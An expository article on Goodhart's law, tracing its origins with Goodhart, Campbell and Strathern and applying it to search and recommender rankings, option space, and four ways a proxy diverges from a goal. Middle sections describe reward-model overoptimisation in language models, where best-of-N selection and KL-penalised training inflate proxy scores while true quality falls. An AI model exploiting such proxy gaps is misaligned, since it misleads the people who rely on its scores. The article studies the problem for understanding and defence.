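# Goodhart's law and proxy metrics: how a rising score can hide a loss of options

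## Goodhart's law and the numbers that steer ranking systems

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed a version of it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Other writers have since applied it to school tests, police statistics and university audits. It also applies to search engines, video sites and social networks, which choose what to show people using numbers such as predicted clicks or minutes watched. Each of these numbers is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer or the user actually cares about, which is usually hard to measure. A proxy metric can rise while the service gets worse, or while the person using it has fewer real options.

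Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment in which a bug caused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to show very poor results to some of its users. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Judged by those numbers alone, the bug was an improvement. Bing's share of all web searches and its revenue per search were among the top long-term goals of the company's executives, and many projects had incentives to raise them.

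Queries rose because people who did not find an answer in the main results searched again. Bing's revenue rose because people clicked more often on the advertisements, which had not got worse and so looked relatively useful next to the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes in more money for a while, and then loses customers to other shops.

To find a better number, they split the monthly query count into three factors:

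distinct queries per month = (users per month) × (sessions per user) × (distinct queries per session)

A session starts with a query and ends after the user has been inactive for half an hour. The experimenters fix the first factor when they divide users into groups, so it can't show whether a change helped or hurt. The third factor should fall when search improves, because people finish their tasks in fewer attempts, but it also falls when people give up. That leaves sessions per user, which rises when satisfied people come back, and Bing made it a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ends and the next begins.

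Amazon had a similar problem with pop-up ads, which raised short-term revenue in tests. Linden (2012) recalls that the ads stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and long-term revenue. But a jump in revenue is not in itself a sign of harm. Kohavi's later textbook, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a change to the layout of ad titles on Bing that raised revenue by 12%, then worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The increase was large enough to set off an automatic alarm for suspicious results, but it held up in repeated tests, and the main measures of user experience did not significantly suffer. Revenue per user rose both in this test and in the test with the bug, so other measurements were needed to tell them apart.

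### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Bing increased queries by annoying people, though nobody there intended to. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when someone notices that a number has correlated with success and starts using it to guide decisions.

Goodhart encountered the problem at the Bank of England, where he studied the demand for money, which is how much money people and firms want to hold at a given level of incomes and interest rates. In 1970 his estimates suggested a fairly stable relationship, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred to use the broad measure. It also used the finding to argue against direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it keep control through interest rates alone. The new regime began in 1971. According to Goodhart's *Whither Now?* (1997),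 broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation for it broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, although the equation for M1 kept working.

Critics blamed lax monetary policy, while Goodhart put much of the blame on the change of regime. Banks now competed so hard for deposits that some customers could borrow money and deposit it again at a profit, which raised the money total without matching growth in the economy. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the one that failed worst was almost always the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

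He turned this into a joke at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia hosted the conference and published the papers in 1976. It lists his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to mention the law. In its usual wording, the law says that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart quotes this version in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, and calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. His 1997 recollection words the law slightly differently and refers specifically to governments.

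The evidence was limited. The oil shock and the property boom would have disturbed many economic relationships in those years whether or not anyone was targeting them. Still, the indicators that central banks chose to target failed worst. Selection may partly explain this, since central banks tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record, and some of that steadiness was probably luck.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to the subject through evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

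One of Campbell's examples shows why the second claim matters. Some American police departments were under pressure to improve their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. They could easily evade this pressure by leaving complaints unrecorded, which spoils the statistic. Plea bargaining allowed a worse abuse, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. The clearance rate went up, and the courts rewarded criminals for false confessions. Campbell also described an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test, and taught the pupils the answers to some of its questions. He took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

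The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. She was restating the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written nearly the same sentence a year earlier and attached Goodhart's name to it. Her own concern was examinations, and she argued that once everyone expects good results, the results become less useful for telling candidates apart.

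The three statements make different claims, though people quote them interchangeably. Goodhart's is about prediction, where two quantities that used to move together stop doing so. The £M3 figure was still accurate, but it no longer indicated what the Bank wanted to know. Campbell's law is a matter of degree. More reliance on a number brings more corruption, and the damage extends to the activity itself as well as the number. Strathern's version drops both the government and the words "tend to", so it covers any measure anywhere. Taken literally, it is too strong, because Bing's ad titles raised a target without any detectable loss elsewhere.

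According to alexwlchan's *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, the psychologist Cat Hicks thinks that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, strays further by defining the law as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour, which none of the three authors claimed. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) think the term may have become ambiguous through such wide use, and they separate four mechanisms that go by the name.

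It is also disputed whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell "arguably" has precedence, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two as independent discoveries, with Campbell's the earlier. Both papers were printed in 1976, but Campbell had presented a version of his at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. If that version contained the law, he preceded Goodhart by fourteen months. Jeff Rodamar, who has made the fullest case for Campbell, traces formulations of the idea back to 1969. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991), the text of a 1971 talk, contains a weaker precursor. Campbell argued there that elections need elaborate safeguards because votes matter to government, and that opinion surveys would run into similar trouble if governments began to act on them. He described the pressure to corrupt a measure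 but did not state the general law. Campbell probably had the broader idea first, and Goodhart probably reached the narrower one by himself.

### What a ranking system does

A ranking system puts items in order for a person. A search engine does this in response to a query. A recommender system often has no query, so it scores items for a user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Search results also tend to be much less personalized than recommendations (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). Otherwise, the two work similarly, typically in four steps.

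A video site with millions of videos cannot examine every one each time someone opens the page, so its ranking system first uses a fast, rough method to pick a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, such as videos watched by people with similar histories. It removes any that break the site's rules. A slower, more accurate model then gives each remaining candidate a relevance score, an estimate of how well it fits this user. The score is often a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance of a click and the expected number of minutes watched. The system sorts the candidates by score, perhaps with a few extra rules (no more than two videos in a row from one channel, say), and fills the page from the top. It then logs what the user does, and those records become training data for later versions of the model.

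The log contains responses only to the videos that the system put on the page. A video that never gets through the candidate stage collects no clicks, however much the user would have liked it, so the data contain no evidence that leaving it out was a mistake.

The people who run such a system track its progress with a handful of numbers on a dashboard. The simplest is the click rate: if the site displays a video 1,000 times and users click on it 50 times, the click rate is 5%. A click shows that a title or picture attracted someone, not that the video was any good. Click counts can also be inaccurate. Kohavi and colleagues describe code that slightly slowed Bing down whenever a user clicked on a result, after which clicks appeared to rise. The delay had given browsers more time to report each click, so fewer went unrecorded.

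Watch time, the number of minutes people spend on videos, is harder than clicks to inflate with a misleading title, because a disappointed viewer leaves. But half an hour of watch time may mean that the viewer was absorbed, was searching for one useful minute, or had left the room while the next video started automatically. Clicks and watch time both count as engagement, the general term for such recorded behaviour.

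A third kind of number comes from offline tests, in which engineers run a ranking method on stored data before any user sees it. They start from a set of items with relevance grades, from human judges or from past behaviour, and check whether the method puts the best items at the top. A common measure for this is NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. If the item in position *i* has the grade rel(*i*), then for the first *k* positions:

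DCG = rel(1)/log₂(2) + rel(2)/log₂(3) + … + rel(*k*)/log₂(*k*+1)

NDCG = DCG ÷ (the highest DCG that any ordering of the same graded items could reach)

The logarithms reduce the credit for items lower in the ranking, since fewer people look there. The division scales the result to between 0 and 1, where 1 means no other ordering would have scored higher.

Each term in the sum depends only on one item's grade and position. Suppose someone searches for "jaguar", and the graded items include three nearly identical articles about the car, each with a grade of 3, and one article about the animal with a grade of 2. A page with the three car articles has a DCG of 3 + 1.89 + 1.5 = 6.39, which is the maximum, so its NDCG is 1. If the article about the animal replaces the third car article, the DCG falls to 5.89 and the NDCG to 0.92. The second page is more useful to anyone who meant the animal and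 hardly less useful to anyone who meant the car, who still has two articles that say the same thing. An engineer who tunes the system for NDCG will still prefer the near-duplicates. Some variants of the measure reduce the credit for repetition, but the standard formula does not.

Before a change reaches everyone, it usually has to pass an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to the old version (A) or the new one (B) and compares the averages of its chosen metrics. Bing (2013) described starting with a small experiment and then widening it to about 10% of users. Random assignment makes the comparison good evidence of cause and effect. Companies need this evidence because intuition is a poor guide. At Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas that teams tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. But a test covers only the metrics the company has chosen and the period in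 which it runs, so the bug at Bing and the pop-ups at Amazon could both do well in sound experiments.

These problems don't justify abandoning metrics. Stray and colleagues point out that most AI technology works by optimising some set of metrics, so anyone who wants a recommender to stop optimising for engagement has to say what it should optimise for instead. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook, that Bing weighed revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience. That combination guards against driving people away, but it is a poor measure of how much choice remains for those who stay.

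### Option space

A person's option space is everything they could see or choose, including by acting to change what the system offers. "Option space" is a working term, because researchers have no single name for the idea. Economists who study freedom of choice write about "opportunity sets" and have proposed formal ways to compare them. In machine learning, "recourse" means a person's ability to change an algorithm's decision by changing something within their power. In studies of recommender systems, "reachability" refers to whether a user can get the system to recommend a given item.

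Much of the confusion about whether recommenders narrow people's choices comes from treating four different sets as one. The catalogue is everything the service holds. The shown set is what the system puts on the user's screen during some period. The reachable set is every item the user could get the system to recommend through some permitted action, such as rating a film or following a channel. The consumed set is what the user watches, reads or buys.

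Suppose a film service has 10,000 films. One evening it shows a subscriber 40 of them, and she watches one. By rating films differently, she could eventually bring about 3,000 others onto her page, but no rating would ever bring up the rest. If doing nothing counts as a permitted action, and if she watches only what the service recommends, then the films she watches are among those she is shown, which are among those she can reach, which are among those in the catalogue.

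Their sizes can still change independently. The service might buy another 5,000 films, none of which would ever score high enough to appear for her. It could truthfully advertise a bigger catalogue, but her reachable set would be the same as before. It might also replace all 40 films on her page every day while drawing them from the same few hundred, so her page would look varied without her reachable set growing.

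The consumed set is the easiest to record and the easiest to misread, because two subscribers with different options can have identical viewing histories. One may watch only westerns because she loves them, though she could reach thousands of other films by rating a few titles, while another does so because the system keeps recommending them whatever he does.

Any claim about reachability also depends on which actions count. If searching counts, someone who knows what to type can reach nearly the whole catalogue, and that may be enough for a film with a familiar title. Search helps less with unfamiliar items. Stray and colleagues note that news cannot depend on queries alone, because readers do not yet know about the events they would have to search for.

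Asking people whether they feel in control is also not enough. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that dummy controls, which do nothing, may make users more satisfied, and that users may fail to notice even large effects from controls that work. The usual measurements don't show whether users have control either. Click rate and watch time describe what people consumed out of what the system showed them, NDCG scores a list that the system has produced or would produce, and an A/B test compares averages of such numbers between two groups. Finding out whether a user could have reached a film requires working out what the system would have recommended if the user had behaved differently, but the log records only what the user did.

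## Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant call the goal *G* and the proxy metric *M*. They imagine a decision-maker who cannot observe *G* and so keeps only the options whose *M* is above some threshold. A higher threshold means stronger selection. Selection in ranking systems is very strong. For example, a site that shows 40 films out of 10,000 keeps the top 0.4%.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" calls a failure regressional when selecting for a high value of the proxy *M* also selects for the error in *M*. A failure is extremal when selection reaches values so unusual that the relationship between *M* and the goal seen among ordinary options no longer holds. In a causal failure, the decision-maker's action breaks that relationship, and in an adversarial failure, someone with different aims breaks it. Several of these failures often happen together.

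### Regressional: high scores are partly luck

The simplest model treats the proxy as the goal plus random error:

*M* = *G* + *X*

Here *X* is independent of *G* and averages zero. A film's average star rating works roughly like this when only a few people have rated it. The rating may be high because the film is good, or because the first few viewers happened to be generous. Films at the top of the list are usually there for both reasons.

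To find out how good a high-scoring item really is, measure *G* and *M* from their averages and suppose that *G* and *X* both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best prediction of *G* from *M* is then a straight line whose slope is Cov(*G*, *M*) ÷ Var(*M*). Because *X* is independent of *G*, the covariance of *G* with *M* is just Var(*G*), and Var(*M*) is Var(*G*) + Var(*X*). So for an item with score *m*:

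E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) ÷ (Var(*G*) + Var(*X*))

If the goal and the error have equal variances, the slope is one half. An item that scores 3 above average is expected to be 1.5 above average on the goal, with the other 1.5 expected to come from error. When the goal and the error have identical distributions, the same answer follows from symmetry, because each contributes equally to the score on average.

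In this case, an item that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and an item that scores 6 has one of 3. Each extra point of score adds half a point of expected goal value, so the best policy is still to pick the item with the highest score, while expecting only half that score in goal value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, the slope becomes (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). The slope is negative only if *c* is below −*a*, in which case the proxy would have been negatively correlated with the goal from the start and nobody would have chosen it. So as long as the goal and error are jointly normal, a proxy that helps at first keeps helping. The correlation between score and goal among the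 selected items still falls towards zero, even while the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign".

The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average by the fraction in the formula. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving prompts for language models, does this for a series of tests in which the experimenters kept the version with the largest observed gain. The observed gains compounded to 29.4%, which was an overestimate because the winner in each round tended to be the version whose measurement chance had inflated most.

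Shrinking every score toward the average by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, but noisier scores should shrink more, which can change the order. Suppose films on a site average 3.5 stars, their true averages have a variance of 0.25, and individual ratings of the same film have a variance of 1. A film with three ratings, all five stars, shrinks to about 4.1. A film with 2,000 ratings that average 4.4 stays at 4.4 and moves ahead.

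Manheim and Garrabrant say that this kind of failure "cannot be avoided", since any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the highest scores. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* accepts that the effect is unavoidable when a fixed metric is optimised without constraint, but treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid. The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that the regressional case belongs under Goodhart's law at all. That objection has some force, because the Bank of England's equation for broad money broke down rather than just becoming a bit less accurate than it had looked.

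### When harder selection stops helping

John Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising a reasonable proxy is worse than doing nothing, and concludes that such a model needs trade-offs. In the old story he uses as an example, officials judge a Soviet nail factory by the number of nails it makes, and it turns out masses of tiny, useless ones. Buying more machines raises the count without changing the size of the nails, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. Shrinking the mould also raises the count but makes the nails smaller, which can still help if they were far too big to begin with. A real factory, however, has usually already made every improvement that involves no trade-off. After that, it can raise the count only by making the nails smaller or weaker, and if the managers keep doing so, the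 value of the output eventually falls.

A discussion below the essay illustrates this with two numbers. Suppose the goal is *x* + *y*, only *x* is measurable, and *x*² + *y*² cannot exceed 2. Well inside this limit, raising *x* raises the goal. The goal peaks at 2, when *x* = *y* = 1. Raising *x* to its maximum of 1.41 forces *y* down to 0, and the goal falls to 1.41.

Harder selection can also fail without any trade-off, if very large errors are common enough. How common they are depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get bigger. Huge errors are almost impossible in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but they turn up occasionally in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, as very large fortunes do.

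Suppose half the items on a site are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a goal value of 0. Each item's score is its goal value plus an error. The table gives the expected goal value of an item with a given score when the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, or power-law with a density that falls as *x*^−3.5 from a minimum of 1.

| Error | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
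|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.99 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Exponential | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Power law | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

A bad item needs an error of 10 to score 10, and a good item needs an error of 9. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so an item that scores 10 is almost certainly good. Under the power law, it is only 1.4 times as likely. At a score of 100, the two errors that the power law would have to produce are almost equally likely, so the score is almost no help in telling good items from bad. Under the power law, picking items that score 2 would work much better than picking items that score 100.

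El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out these patterns for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected goal rises and then levels off, by their formula at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection is useless but harmless. With power-law errors, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. This is their strong version, in which *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the top scores. If the goal instead has a heavy tail, with a few items enormously better than the rest, and such items are more common than errors of the same size, the highest scores are very reliable.

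Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove conditions under which each outcome occurs. As in the simple model, they assume *M* = *G* + *X*, where *G* and *X* are independent and *G* has a finite mean.

- Selection becomes useless, so that E[*G* | *M* ≥ *t*] returns to the plain average E[*G*] as *t* grows, if *X* is subexponential and *t*^*p* × P(*G* > *t*) ÷ P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* > 1. "Subexponential" means roughly that when two errors add up to something huge, a single huge error is almost always responsible. The other condition requires the goal's tail to be clearly lighter than the error's.
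- Selection helps without limit, so that E[*G* | *M* ≥ *t*] goes to infinity, if P(*X* > *t* + 1) ÷ P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero and *G* has no upper bound. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors don't, because for them the ratio is constant.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first outcome. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier online version of the argument, objected that the goal ends up no worse than if nobody had optimised anything.

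Results can be much worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every item, but its tail is heaviest for the worst items. Selecting hard enough on *M* then makes the expected goal infinitely bad. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that selection can end up worse than picking at random even without heavy tails. If the errors are normal but vary most among the worst items, the very highest scores go to bad items. In one of their simulations where this form of selection backfired, the proxy still ranked pairs of items correctly 83% of the time. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case in which the largest errors fall on the items with the lowest goal values. The goal then falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

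Whether selection helps at first also depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a small set of possible outputs, when a system draws *n* of them and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. If the proxy overrates outputs that are rare and poor, the true reward first climbs to about 0.68 as *n* grows, because the rare outputs still seldom turn up. With *n* in the thousands, they nearly always turn up, and the true reward falls towards 0.10. If the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

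### How often this happens in practice

The best evidence comes from language models, where developers use a reward model, a program trained to score answers, as a proxy for how good the answers are. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two open reward models. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Yet other researchers had already found in experiments that optimising against reward models eventually made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, since whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score may also make it bad.

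Gui and colleagues tested whether picking the top-scored of *N* answers ever became worse as *N* grew. They used 13 reward models and five kinds of task with checkable answers, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two programs and had lost six percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others did worse than a random choice even with only two programs to choose from, and the worst of them lost 17 points.

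A small cap on *N* recovered about nine percentage points on average in the six bad combinations, but it is hard to know in advance where a cap is needed. The top-scored of 64 answers comes from the best-scoring 1% about half the time, so a fault confined to that 1% can have a large effect while barely changing any average. Gui and colleagues therefore check how good the top-scored answers are, which requires answers already marked as right or wrong. In their data, this check predicted trouble very well, though ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead uses the shape of the scores' tail, which requires no marked answers. Gui and colleagues could not test the full method, but a crude measure of that kind did no better than chance in their comparison.

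A rising curve can also turn down later. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, results were still improving at 512 draws, although the theory shows that they must eventually return to the average. These experiments show that the failure is real but far from universal. They did not involve films or web pages, so we can't tell from them how often relevance scores fail in this way.

### Extremal: selection leaves familiar territory

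Extremal failure occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal, which the regressional model treats as constant, changes at high values of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Or the model may be right for that range while different rules apply beyond it. For example, wind speed rises with height differently near the ground than it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so even a perfect formula for low altitudes fails higher up.

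Users of a hypothetical video site mostly watch clips of two to twenty minutes. Among these, the videos people watch longest tend to be the ones they like best, so the site starts ranking by expected minutes watched. Its top recommendation is now a ten-hour recording of rain, which people leave on while they sleep. The watch time is real, but the relationship between watch time and liking held among short clips, and this is a different kind of video.

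The options that selection favours are usually those with the least data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and well calibrated, using data from a randomised experiment and separate data to check the result. The decision that the model rates highest has a predicted benefit close to the best that any decision could achieve, but its actual benefit is zero. The model's errors are concentrated where there are few observations, so they hardly affect its average accuracy, but the search for the best decision leads to them.

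A good ranking can widen these gaps. In the mathematical model of *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), people weigh the effort of looking at another result against the chance that it is better. Once the ranking is informative enough, they always stop at the top result. This is sensible, but the log then contains no observations of lower results.

The remedy for extremal failure is to stop optimizing before the proxy reaches values that nobody has checked. A video site can cap the credit a video gets for watch time, or choose at random among the top few percent of videos instead of always recommending the top one. It can also collect data on unusual videos before trusting their scores.

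Developers of language models often use a softer limit, subtracting from the score a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have shifted from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score without limit by very rarely producing a hugely overrated answer, because such a rare change adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more weight to outputs the new model has made much more common. They prove that this limits how far the proxy score can inflate, even with heavy tails.

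### Causal: the action breaks the link

Causal failure requires an intervention that changes the options, rather than a selection among them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both may go up, but the correlation between them will probably weaken because those skills, which affect both scores, no longer vary much between students. The teacher could also intervene at some step between learning and the score, or change the marks directly, in which case the marks no longer measure learning at all.

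Suppose a video site notices that people who finish more videos are more likely to renew their subscriptions. It makes the next video start automatically, and the number of finished videos jumps. Renewals don't change, because people had been finishing videos and renewing because they enjoyed what they watched, and automatic playback doesn't make the videos more enjoyable. The delay that made more of Bing's clicks register was an even purer case, since it raised the count without improving anything else that people wanted.

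No statistical correction to the old data can fix this. The site needs an A/B test that changes the proxy the way it plans to, then measures the goal or something closer to it, in this case renewals.

Tests on stored data are especially weak here, because the people in the data cannot react. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a toy recommender in which every item is a number and the user's own taste is 0.2. After each recommendation, the user asks for something higher or lower, but their requests drift towards what they have already seen. The designers choose among versions of the recommender by testing them on a simulated user whose own taste counts for as much as 50 past recommendations, while the real user's taste counts for only 5.

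El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 versions, which differed in how strongly they responded to each request. Scores in the test had a correlation of 0.8 with scores for the real user. The version that did best in the test scored 61,099 there but only 986 with the real user, for whom another version would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows that the version designers pick can do very badly with the real user even when the correlation across all versions is high.

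### Adversarial: other people respond to the metric

Adversarial failure involves someone else who knows or guesses the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law and the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them for the reward. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. The category overlaps with the others, because an adversary can exploit noise, extreme values or causal links, but it is still worth separating because adversaries adapt when the decision-maker fixes the problem.

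Early search engines such as AltaVista, launched in 1995, relied mainly on matching the words in a query with the words on a page. The companies kept their methods secret, but Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, infer this reliance on word matching from the tricks that worked. Web authors stuffed their pages with words that people were likely to search for, and often hid the extra text from readers. Matching words had been a reasonable guide to relevance, but it became a worse one when authors began to write for the search engine instead of for readers.

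In the late 1990s Google introduced PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from important pages. In a simplified version, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 8 and four outgoing links adds 2 to the score of each page it links to. Authors can write anything on their own pages, but they can't add links on other people's pages, so the new proxy looked much harder to manipulate, and some people called Google "unspammable".

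Website owners then tried to get more links. According to Deepak P and colleagues, guides to "link building" advise owners either to ask for links or to buy them. A link had been a useful proxy because it usually meant that someone thought a page was worth visiting, but a paid link doesn't mean that. Owners also had a reason to spend time gathering links instead of improving their pages. Since a page's PageRank is the same for every query, a well-linked page could outrank a more relevant one. Pages with too few links could be missing from search results, either because their scores were too low or because the software that collects pages by following links never found them.

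Deepak P and colleagues wrote a political critique and did not measure how much worse search results became. Even so, ranking by links, combined with word matching, remained the dominant approach to web search for more than two decades. A proxy can evidently lose some of its value under attack and still be better than the alternatives.

Keeping the metric secret helps for a while, but thousands of website owners can experiment and will probably work it out. It is better to choose a proxy that outsiders can't easily manipulate, as Google did, and to expect to revise it when they learn how. Any system that directs attention has this problem, including feeds where creators adapt their posts to the ranking.

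### Which failures reduce a user's options

Regressional failure mainly makes the score misleading. If every score is equally noisy, the ranking is still the best guess, and a good film with unluckily low early ratings can rise as it gets more. But shrinkage, the remedy, pulls the scores of films with few ratings towards the average. If people are never shown films with average scores, a new film may never collect the ratings that would raise its score.

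Extremal failure worsens the selection of videos the system shows but removes nothing from the catalogue, so a cap on watch time may be enough to bring the good videos back. But if the ten-hour recordings rank first whatever the user watches or rates, the reachable set shrinks for as long as the scoring rule stays in place.

Causal and adversarial failures can reduce a user's options more directly, because they change people and content as well as scores. The user in the toy recommender drifts away from their own taste and starts asking for something else, so even a system that gave them exactly what they asked for would now offer the wrong things. On the web, search may not find a page without links, even for someone who types exactly the right words. If authors put their effort into links instead of writing, the catalogue gets worse, and a better ranking formula cannot quickly fix that.

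## How optimising some features drains the rest

A proxy metric can be accurate and safe from cheating and still fail because it leaves out something people value. The nail count in Wentworth's story, for example, left out the size of the nails.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) build a general model of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a recommender system as their example. They first presented the work in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One referee welcomed it as a formal version of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's informal argument that a system that optimises a function of only some variables will often push the others to extreme values (NeurIPS review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020).

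### The model

The model describes the state of the world, or of a service, by *L* numerical features, all of which the person who sets the goal values. The true utility *U* measures how good a state is overall, and it rises whenever any feature rises and the others stay the same.

Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The features also use up a shared resource, such as money or space on a page. A cost function rises with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit, so the features can't all increase without limit.

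An optimiser, which could be a program or a team of engineers, then changes the state to raise a proxy. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the other features "unmentioned". Their only assumptions about the optimiser are that it keeps to feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value. The model has no statistical error, so the results that follow don't depend on chance.

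### Why the unmentioned features fall to the floor

Suppose the optimiser has reached a state with the highest feasible proxy score, while diversity, which the proxy leaves out, is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would reduce the state's cost without changing its proxy score. Because cost changes continuously, there would then be room within the limit for a small increase in a feature the proxy includes, such as revenue. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the first state could not have had the highest score. The same argument applies to every feature the proxy leaves out, so all of them must be at their floors when the proxy is at its maximum.

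This proof does not use true utility, so the result holds even if people value diversity enormously, because the optimiser has no information about that. Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the result also holds when the proxy contains nothing people value, only something that used to be correlated with it. If people care about *x*, and the system optimises *y* because the two have tended to rise together, full optimisation still drives *x* to its minimum whenever both draw on the same resource. This is one explanation of why correlations disappear once someone starts to rely on them.

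Draining a feature can be the right thing to do. In one of Neth's examples, the feasible states satisfy *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. A unit of either feature uses up the same share of the limit, but a unit of *y* adds twice as much utility, so the best policy is to put all 5 units into *y*. Optimising the proxy leads to the same state.

### A recommender with four features

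The designer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement (meaningful interactions, for example), the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four:

*U* = revenue + quality + diversity + well-being

The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. This limit represents the user's finite attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designer settles for a proxy made up of revenue and quality.

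Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the service starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it high diversity and well-being, but they do not give starting values. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6, and every floor is zero. The squares of these starting values add up to 90, so most of the budget is already in use. Suppose also that the optimiser raises revenue and quality together, and that diversity and well-being split the remaining budget equally.

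| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
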